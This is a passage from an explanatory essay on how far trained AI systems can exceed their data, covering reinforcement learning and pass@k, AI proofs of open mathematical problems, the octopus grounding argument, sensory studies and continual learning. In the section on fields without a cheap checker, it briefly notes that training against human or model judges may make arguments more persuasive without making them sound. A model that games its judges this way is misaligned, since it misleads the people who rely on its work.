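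But preventing collapse doesn't by itself make a model better. If 10 percent of a model's solutions are right, a training set made from all of them is 90 percent wrong. A checker can pick out the right ones, which gives the model information it didn't have. Developers who hope to supplement the limited supply of human text therefore need a good way to choose which machine-written text to use.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or only select it?

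A checker can only reward solutions that the model already produces at least occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods therefore make a model more reliable without extending what it can do. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

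1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2 percent of tries will nearly always fail on a single try. In 256 tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 percent.

The trained models did better with a single try, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

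| | Success per try, problem A | Success per try, problem B | Average score, 1 try | Average score, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The original models sometimes reached correct answers through sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read one model's solutions to 25 school-level problems it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover for a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Training raised its single-try score by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved within 64 tries fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

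Even if training only selects among answers a pretrained model can already write, this doesn't limit the system to the human level, because the model can already write solutions that no person has written. Selection is also useful in practice, because a user who receives 256 answers, five of them right, can't do much with them without a way to tell which five.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many tries it got. But on some mathematics tests, the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings.

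Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, looked for the reason using a task where they could check every step. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter, using rules such as "replace dff with b". It first practised individual replacements. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for ending with the right letter. On harder problems, doing one replacement at a time took more text than the model was allowed, so it needed shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can replace "bae" with "a" in one step.

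The original model solved 17.5 percent of the 80 test problems in 1,024 tries, and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries. It had found many valid shortcuts and reused them on new problems. The original model might have solved more problems without these shortcuts if it had been allowed to write longer answers. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar results when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits.

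They also trained the model to imitate its own successful solutions. It improved faster at first but soon levelled off, because some solutions reached the right letter despite containing invalid steps, and the model copied those steps too. GRPO also trains on the failed solutions, so an invalid step becomes less likely if it appears more often in them than in successful ones.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how better selection can amount to a new ability. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its success on each step to 70 percent, it solves the whole problem about 17 percent of the time. They trained models only on single operations from unfamiliar kinds of algebra. The models' success on problems with two to five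 operations closely followed the product of their success rates on the single operations.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many tries the model gets. A model that succeeds 0.24 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 tries. On a longer problem, though, no practical number of tries may be enough. A model that gets each of 50 steps right half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ tries, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time would succeed on about 36 percent of them. Only the second model can solve the problem in practice, although in a strict sense the first could too, since a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

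Being good at the steps is not always enough, though. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models that could carry out every step reliably but still did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the checker to reward. They began to improve after a modest amount of training on how to combine the steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used tasks with data structures and likewise concludes that practising skills separately doesn't teach a model to combine them. The algebra problems may have been easier in this respect, because the expression shows which operations to do.

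Some problems remain out of reach even after successful training. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. They could then handle harder versions of the tasks and combinations of skills, but scored close to zero on different kinds of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path. Qu's view, that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand, fits these results better than a general claim that it does or doesn't add ability. Reinforcement learning can build up abilities that were almost absent, if there is some success to start from.

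### Results on open problems

Open problems are a useful test, since a model can't have copied a solution that nobody had found. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and presented them as progress on 372 mathematical problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63 percent of those problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on roughly 9 percent of them. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Most of the results were general proofs, and only about a fifth were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases.

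Not all of OpenAI's manuscripts were correct. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

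About 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This is much stronger evidence than a manuscript alone, but the computer confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the one mathematicians care about. For example, if someone wanted to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but wrote "whole numbers" instead of "primes", the computer would accept a trivial proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

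A similar difficulty had already come up with OpenAI's most famous result. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the one in the paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denied.

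Larger claims followed in October and November. The table lists their status as reported by Hindustan Times, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

| Claim | What developers released | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how long some logic problems take to solve, is false (OpenAI, October) | The model's text and a Lean proof | Three specialists are examining it, two of whom helped propose the hypothesis |
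| Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a rigorous mathematical basis (OpenAI, October) | No proof yet; it runs to 1,147 pages | A committee of physicists wants to be convinced before releasing it |
| Some expressions are easy to define but impossible to calculate efficiently, known as VP ≠ VNP (OpenAI and Anthropic separately, November) | Papers and Lean proofs | Three separate checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof; no full review by mathematicians is on record |

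Many of these results may need repairs, but unless almost all of them fail, systems trained largely on human work have solved problems that the people who produced that work had not. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even if models only apply human techniques faster and more persistently, that is one way for students to surpass their teachers. It also says that models' skills do not yet seem general enough to beat the best people at the most visionary research, though that comment predates the results of autumn 2026.

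### Fields without a cheap checker

Mathematics and programming have the kind of checker that reinforcement learning needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists other signals that a computer can produce automatically, such as whether a plan satisfies its constraints and how well a design scores in a simulator. Many kinds of work lack such signals. For example, no program can reliably score a history of the French Revolution, a legal strategy or a plan for reorganising a hospital.

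In such fields, the strongest argument that learned systems can't exceed people rests on the practical difficulty of testing new ideas. If a set of software tests takes one second, a single computer can check 86,400 attempts a day. If a trial takes five years to show whether a treatment prolongs life, researchers can run several at once, but they can use the results of one to improve the next only about twice a decade. Each trial is also expensive and exposes patients to risk.

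Developers can ask people to judge the answers, or train another model to predict those judgements. Both methods are faster than waiting for results, but they reward whatever the judges like. A judge who cannot spot the flaw in a legal argument will mark it as highly as a sound one. Further training may then make the model's arguments more persuasive without making them better.

Recorded outcomes can sometimes replace a checker. A hospital's files record treatments and what happened afterwards, and a model can learn from them by prediction, as with the ammonia reading. But the files don't show what would have happened under a different treatment. For example, if doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, those patients may have died more often even though the drug helped them.

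People also learn slowly when they rarely find out whether they were right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that simple statistical rules did better. A model could probably match those experts easily, but finding out whether its forecasts about the distant future were any better might take decades.

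## Is text missing something that bodies and senses supply?

A language model learns mostly from what people chose to write down, and they rarely write down what anyone can see or feel. A recipe may say to knead the dough until it is smooth without explaining how hard to push. Some people conclude that a system trained on text alone can never really understand what it reads, and the best-known argument for this is a thought experiment about an octopus.

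### The octopus argument

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who both study language and computing, published an argument based on a thought experiment. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict each person's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. The octopus handles small talk well. But when the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

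The argument behind the story goes roughly like this:

1. The form of language is the part that others can observe, such as marks on a page.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Bender and Koller write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to convey with it.
3. The text used to train a language model contains only the e's.
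4. The model therefore cannot learn the relation, however much text it has.

This is a claim of impossibility, and its last step is the weakest. What people intend affects what they write, so the e's contain evidence about the i's. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) compares the octopus to early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing what the lights were. Their first theories were wrong, but preferring simpler theories helped them find better ones, and the octopus could have the same preference.

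Guerzhoy asks students to imagine the octopus using the tides to work out which words are about tides, then using those words to follow conversations about physics. Because the octopus can feel the tides, this example doesn't rely on text alone, so he also asks whether numbers such as π, which appear in the messages themselves, could play the same role. He says that Bender and Koller predicted that a model trained only on text could not learn arithmetic, and that later models did.

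Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute step 2 instead. They argue that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, the way the concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online. It is a stamp because someone pays for it so that a letter will be delivered. Most people also know that force equals mass times acceleration without being able to say what mass ultimately is. Text contains much evidence about such relations. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, and that senses and the ability to act would make a model's understanding richer.

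Another reply is that speakers can get their connection to the world through other people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name. A model trained on that community's writing might gain the same connection. The overview also reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

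A learner might never work out from text alone which side of a photograph is the left, because if "left" and "right" were swapped in every text, the texts would describe a mirror-image world just as consistently. But a single labelled photograph would be enough to show which is which. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples that matched colour names to numerical colour codes, and the largest models could then often name other colours correctly. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues calculated in 2016 that about 1 percent of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others, directly or through other definitions. If so, a learner might need to connect only a small part of its vocabulary directly to the world.

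### Do children get more data through their eyes?

In 2024, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a different argument for vision. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He later changed some of the numbers.

| | 2024 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
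| Nerve fibres from both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| **Bytes through the eyes** | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tokens of training text | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Bytes of text** | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| **Eyes compared with text** | 58 times as much | 1.3 times as much |

The arithmetic is right in both versions, but the advantage almost disappears in the second. The lower figure for the eyes is probably more accurate. Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 million bytes a second for two eyes.

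The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from them. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives about 100 million bytes and learns almost nothing. LeCun replies that redundancy helps, because a learner can predict one part of its data from another only if the two are related. He is right that pure noise would teach nothing, but if noise can fill any number of bytes and teach nothing, byte counts are an even worse measure of what there is to learn. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people take in and act on only about 10 bits a second in tasks such as typing and memorising. At that rate, the same 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes. The brain may learn from much more than it acts on, so the useful amount could lie anywhere between 72 megabytes and more than 100 terabytes.

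People who are blind from birth are a better test. Touch and hearing together have roughly 290,000 nerve fibres, compared with 2 million for sight. At one byte per fibre, a blind child would receive about an eighth as much data from the three senses as a sighted child. Yet people whose only disability is blindness generally reach normal intelligence. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that their conceptual knowledge strongly resembles that of sighted people, and that they may be better at understanding complicated sentences. So human intelligence cannot depend on the flow of visual data. This does not show that text is enough, because blind children also touch things, move around and talk with people who respond to them.

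### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought that a person born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow but would not understand what this meant. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking people what colour various things were and how likely two things of the same kind were to share a colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations, and made similar predictions about invented objects.

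So the blind participants understood what colour is for and where it comes from better than they knew particular colours. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had found something similar. In that study, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults put animals in order of size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour (OT, *Elephant or hippo*, 2019). The two groups agreed fairly well on everything except colour, even though colour was the easiest of these for sighted people to describe. If blind people mainly memorised descriptions, they should have done best on colour. They seemed instead to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

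The trouble with colour may arise partly because ordinary language is a poor guide to it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in a reply that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. People often mention a colour because it is unusual. "Black sheep" is a common phrase, for example, although most sheep are white. Cory Paik and colleagues found the same problem in text-only language models in 2021. The colours the models gave for common objects matched the skewed frequencies in text more closely than they matched what people see.

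Some differences between blind and sighted people remain. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) found that the two groups differed in the features they listed for concepts and in the gestures they made. Language can therefore convey much of what sight supplies, but it conveys some of it weakly or not at all.

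### Comparing models' concepts with people's

A similar pattern appears in language models. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used ratings that thousands of people had given to about 4,400 English words. Some ratings covered general features, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing named is. Others covered how much people experience it through each sense or through movements of each part of the body. The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions, but changed one question to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

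People don't agree perfectly with each other, so the test was whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed among themselves. The table gives the number of comparisons in which it did.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| General | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at more than 0.9 for pleasantness but only 0.58 for movements of the legs and feet.

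Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helps. The newer models, GPT-4 and Gemini, trained on pictures as well as text, and their advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM tended to be largest for features related to vision. But the newer models differed in other ways too, and Gemini did not match people on any of the senses despite training on pictures. GPT-4 matched people on taste, which it has never experienced. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their view because it also struggled with the senses and movement, but DeepSeek-V3 was trained on text alone, so a model doesn't need pictures to reach GPT-4's level on this test.

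The gap can also be partly closed without a body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of about 2,400 words. The correlation between which words the model treated as similar in sensory and bodily terms and which words people did rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. Training that presented the information as questions and answers helped much less. All these ratings came from people, so the model was still learning about bodily experience second-hand.

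Models also differ from people on abstract concepts, which one might expect them to learn from text alone. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list properties of such concepts. No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, while answers from different groups of people correlated above 0.9. The models came closer to people when they rated given properties instead of listing their own, so some of the gap may be in which properties they mention.

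None of these studies measures skill. A model could exactly match the human rating of how much people use their hands with a hammer and still be unable to make a robot hit a nail.

### Learning from one child's camera

If text lacks something, developers can add other data. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tried this in 2024 with recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They had 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of his waking life in that period, and paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

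Their model has one network for images and another for words. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of frames and the utterances that went with them.
2. Calculate how similar each frame's numbers are to those of every utterance in the batch.
3. Adjust the parameters so that frames become more similar to their own utterances and less similar to the others.

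If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the model's numbers for the word and for pictures of balls gradually move closer together. Nobody tells the model which object a word refers to, and in many frames the object isn't visible.

The researchers then gave the model a word and four frames from the child's recordings, one of which matched the word. It chose correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A version trained on the same data with the frames and utterances mismatched scored about 27 percent, so the model had learned from the pairing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67 percent. On photographs of objects against a plain background, the model trained on the child's recordings scored only 35 percent.

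The test covered only simple nouns, and people had already transcribed the speech for the model. The result still shows that a network with no inborn knowledge of words or objects can begin to connect the two from a small share of one child's experience when it has pictures, the only thing the octopus lacked.

### Learning from video and robots

In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, tested whether a model could learn basic facts about objects by watching video. They used V-JEPA, which learns by predicting a summary of the hidden parts of a video rather than every pixel. The test was like the drawbridge experiment with infants. The model watched pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. It passed if its predictions were further off for the impossible event.

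V-JEPA was right on 98 percent of the pairs in one set of simple computer-generated scenes, but on only 62 percent in a set filmed with real objects, where guessing would score 50 percent. Even versions trained on a week of video did better than chance, which weakens the case that expectations such as object permanence must be inborn.

Meta then trained a larger version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. Watching video doesn't teach a model what its own movements will do, so the researchers also gave it 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, along with the movements the arms had made. The system considers many possible movements, predicts the result of each, makes the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal, and then repeats the process with a new image. In two laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right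 place in 80 percent of attempts, and a box in 65 percent.

In the same year, the American company Physical Intelligence trained its model π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and text and pictures from the web. The robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though they still made mistakes, for example with unfamiliar drawer handles. Leaving out the web data made the model worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of objects, so text and pictures were useful even for physical work.

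These robots are still far clumsier than a child, partly because nobody has a collection of recorded movements to train on that is as large as the internet's supply of text. The company Generalist AI said in late 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of data from people and robots handling objects, which is about as many hours as 17 children together spend awake in their first four years. It also reported that more data steadily improved its models, but it was evaluating its own product.

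### Text-only systems and learned systems

Some people conclude from arguments about bodies and senses that a system trained only on text lacks something, and others conclude that any learned system does. Bender and Koller argued only for the first conclusion and accepted that a model might learn meaning from data that also connected language to the world. Many leading models now train on images, and some on sound and video, so Bender and Koller's octopus argument does not apply to them.

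Adding cameras or a robot body can't refute the second conclusion, because a robot that runs on a neural network still gets its abilities from training. Searle considered putting his Chinese room inside a robot, and replied that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols he didn't understand. Adding sensors couldn't overcome this objection, but it concerns understanding, so it gives no reason to think that training limits what a robot can do.

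Someone who thinks AI is limited by learning from text without a body would have to name something a body supplies that a learned system could never receive. Touch is probably the best candidate at present. The palm and fingers of one human hand have about 17,000 touch fibres, while many robot grippers have no sense of touch. But the fibres send the brain electrical signals about pressure and vibration, and engineers can build sensors that measure both.

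## Can a model keep learning after its training ends?

Whether developers train a model on text, video or touch, they normally stop adjusting its parameters when they release it. Even telling a chatbot that it did a good job makes no difference to them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. (The developer may use such feedback later, to train the next version.)

Other parts of the system change. The network calculates new activations (the intermediate numbers between input and output) for every input. The software around the model can also store information. Riemer and Peter explain that when ChatGPT seems to remember a user, a separate database holds the facts and a program adds them to the prompt. A correction stored this way helps only that user.

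Developers can also keep updating a model that is already in use. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed says the code editor Cursor does this with the model that suggests code. As he understands it, the company collects data from many users and updates the model with the whole batch. So some trained systems can keep learning, but doing it well is difficult.

### How a prompt can teach a new rule

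Suppose a user gives a language model these lines and asks it to complete the last one:

- spoon: spoonek
- otter: otteruv
- ladder: ladderek
- goose: gooseuv
- beetle:

A capable model will usually answer "beetleuv". It learned in pretraining that otters, geese and beetles are animals, and it gets the invented rule that animals take "-uv" from the prompt. If the user swaps the two endings in the examples, the model answers "beetleek" without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and researchers have several explanations for how it works.

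Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the model in effect does Bayesian inference. Documents tend to keep to one topic and style, so a network that predicts text well has to infer from the beginning of a document what pattern the rest will follow. Suppose the model starts with a 10 percent probability for the animal rule and 90 percent for endings chosen at random. Random endings would fit all four examples one time in 16, so the probability of the rule rises to 64 percent. After ten examples that fit the rule, it would be 99 percent.

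In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a network that continue a pattern by finding an earlier match. First, another part of the network attaches to each token some information about the token before it. An induction head then uses this information to find tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and makes them more likely to come next. "Beetle" has no exact earlier match, but some of these heads also match similar items, such as "otter" and "goose". Disabling induction heads in small networks removed much of their in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was weaker.

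A third account is that the network trains a small temporary model inside its activations. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, then asks what goes with 4. Gradient descent could fit the formula y = wx. If w starts at 0 and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the gradient is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = −15. A step of size 0.2 moves w to 3, which gives the answer 12. A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without storing w. It multiplies each example's answer by the product of the old and new inputs, then adds up the results:

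0.2 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) = 12

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that small transformers trained on problems like this learn to do something very similar. Researchers disagree about whether large language models do it with ordinary text. The accounts are compatible, since the first is about what the network computes and the other two are about how it computes it.

A model may also learn something new from the examples in a prompt, or it may only recognise a familiar task. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels often made models hardly any worse at classifying text, so the models were mostly using the examples to identify the task. But in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, for example by marking positive film reviews as negative, and found that large models tended to follow the reversed labels while small ones did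 not. Large models can therefore learn a rule from the prompt that contradicts their training.

### Where learning from the prompt stops

The prompt can hold only a limited amount of text. In standard attention, the network compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Models can also overlook information in a long input. Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with questions that shared no key words with the passage containing the answer. For example, a long text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of questions correctly with short texts but 69.7 percent with 32,000 tokens. Newer models handle long inputs better, but a longer limit is useful only if the model can find the relevant information.

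A model also loses what it learned during a session when the session ends. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes writing an essay with a model, paragraph by paragraph. Its first suggestions were bad. After he rewrote several paragraphs and showed it the results, it began to make good ones, but in the next session it had to start again.

Some programs summarize their input when it gets too long and continue from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would then often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work earlier in their session, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

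### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to keep a model learning is to continue training it on whatever it encounters, but this can destroy old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with two parameters is enough to show why this happens.

Suppose the model predicts what café customers pay by adding one number for a coffee and another for having a discount card. Both numbers start at 0. In the first month, every customer has a card and pays 2 dollars. Gradient descent raises both numbers equally until each is 1. In the second month, no customer has a card and everyone pays 3 dollars, so only the coffee number changes.

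| Training data | Coffee number | Card number | Predicted price with card | Predicted price without card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1 | 1 | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Then second month | 3 | 1 | 4 (wrong) | 3 (right) |
| Both months mixed | 3 | −1 | 2 (right) | 3 (right) |

The last row shows that the model could store both facts. It forgot the first because nothing in the second month's data penalised getting it wrong.

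In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a network that had learned to add 1 to other numbers lost the skill while learning to add 2. Large models also forget when they are trained further. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites experiments by Luo and colleagues in which further instruction tuning damaged models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones forgot more, perhaps because they started with more ability.

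Training on a single example can do a lot of damage to a model. Javed says this is why Cursor uses large batches, in which the peculiarities of one user's data matter less. But a person who wants to teach a model something specific usually doesn't have a large batch of examples.

### Remedies and their results

One remedy is to store new information outside the network and leave its parameters unchanged. *DYNA* (2026) stores facts in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, so learning a new fact cannot overwrite an old skill. The model still has to find the right entry and use it correctly.

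A model can also keep notes on what worked. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a growing list of lessons improved results by 10.6 percent on tasks such as using simulated apps. They also described a failure in a model that rewrote all its notes after each task. The notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model scored without notes. Their method adds and edits separate entries instead of rewriting all the notes.

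Replay means mixing old examples into the new training data, as in the last row of the café table. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) used it on a model with 2 billion parameters that helps manage computing resources. Without replay, training in stages caused so much forgetting that on one series of tasks the final model did no better than a program that copies the answer to the most similar training example. With replay, the forgetting measure stayed at or below 0.07, and the results came within 0.05 of those from training on everything at once. These are preliminary results from one small model. Replay also requires the old data, which privacy rules may forbid keeping and other companies may never have had.

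A model can sometimes keep learning without keeping all its old data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports on models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations came into use over five years. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives, though these models do only one narrow job.

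Developers can also limit which parameters change. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze a large table of parameters, train two thin tables, and add the product of the thin tables to the large one. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million parameters, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 together have 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. LoRA often reduces forgetting, but not always by much. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested it on old ones. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary training and by 71 percent with LoRA. It fell by 11 percent when they gave the model many memory slots and updated only those most relevant to the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

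Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the parameters where forgetting happens. A language model has a list of numbers for each token, called an output embedding, which it uses to calculate that token's probability. Each training step makes every token except the correct one slightly less probable, so a token that never appears in the new text keeps becoming less probable. Protecting the embeddings of rarely seen tokens prevented between 39.4 and 67.9 percent of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Adding replay raised this to 79.8 percent in a test with Korean text. The protection has to happen during training, because repairing the embeddings afterwards reversed less than 5 percent of the forgetting.

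In test-time training, a program trains the model on the problem it is about to solve. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2025) used prompts containing a few solved examples. They hid one example at a time, trained a small LoRA update to predict it from the others, and then gave the model the actual question. Accuracy on a set of difficult language tasks rose from 50.5 to 57.8 percent, and the gain on ARC puzzles was much larger. The method helps a model learn more from a prompt, but each update was for one task, and the researchers did not combine the updates into lasting knowledge.

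No remedy works best in every case. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several on new subjects, changing facts and tasks that build on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning during use was the most effective way to adapt to changed facts, but it could go wrong when the scores were unreliable. Even if forgetting were solved, privacy would be a reason to keep some information out of the parameters. *RADE* (2026) notes that people can sometimes extract memorised text from a model, so a shared model that learned from one customer's documents might reveal them to another.

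### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, thinks the whole arrangement of training first and using later is a mistake. He set out his view in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The world is far more complex than any mind, partly because it contains so many other minds.
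2. Nobody can therefore teach a system everything in advance, such as what a particular client likes.
3. The system has to learn these things where it works, by acting, seeing what happens and correcting its predictions.
4. Language models learn what people would say, and events during use do not correct their parameters. They are therefore the wrong place to start.

The first three steps are convincing. Sutton believes the corrections must go into the parameters, but the third step doesn't establish this, because a note about the client's tastes might be enough. Step 4 is the weakest. Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton accepted that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it and lose to those who rely on experience and computing. AlphaGo Zero fits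 this pattern. Outside games, though, human text has so far been a very useful starting point.

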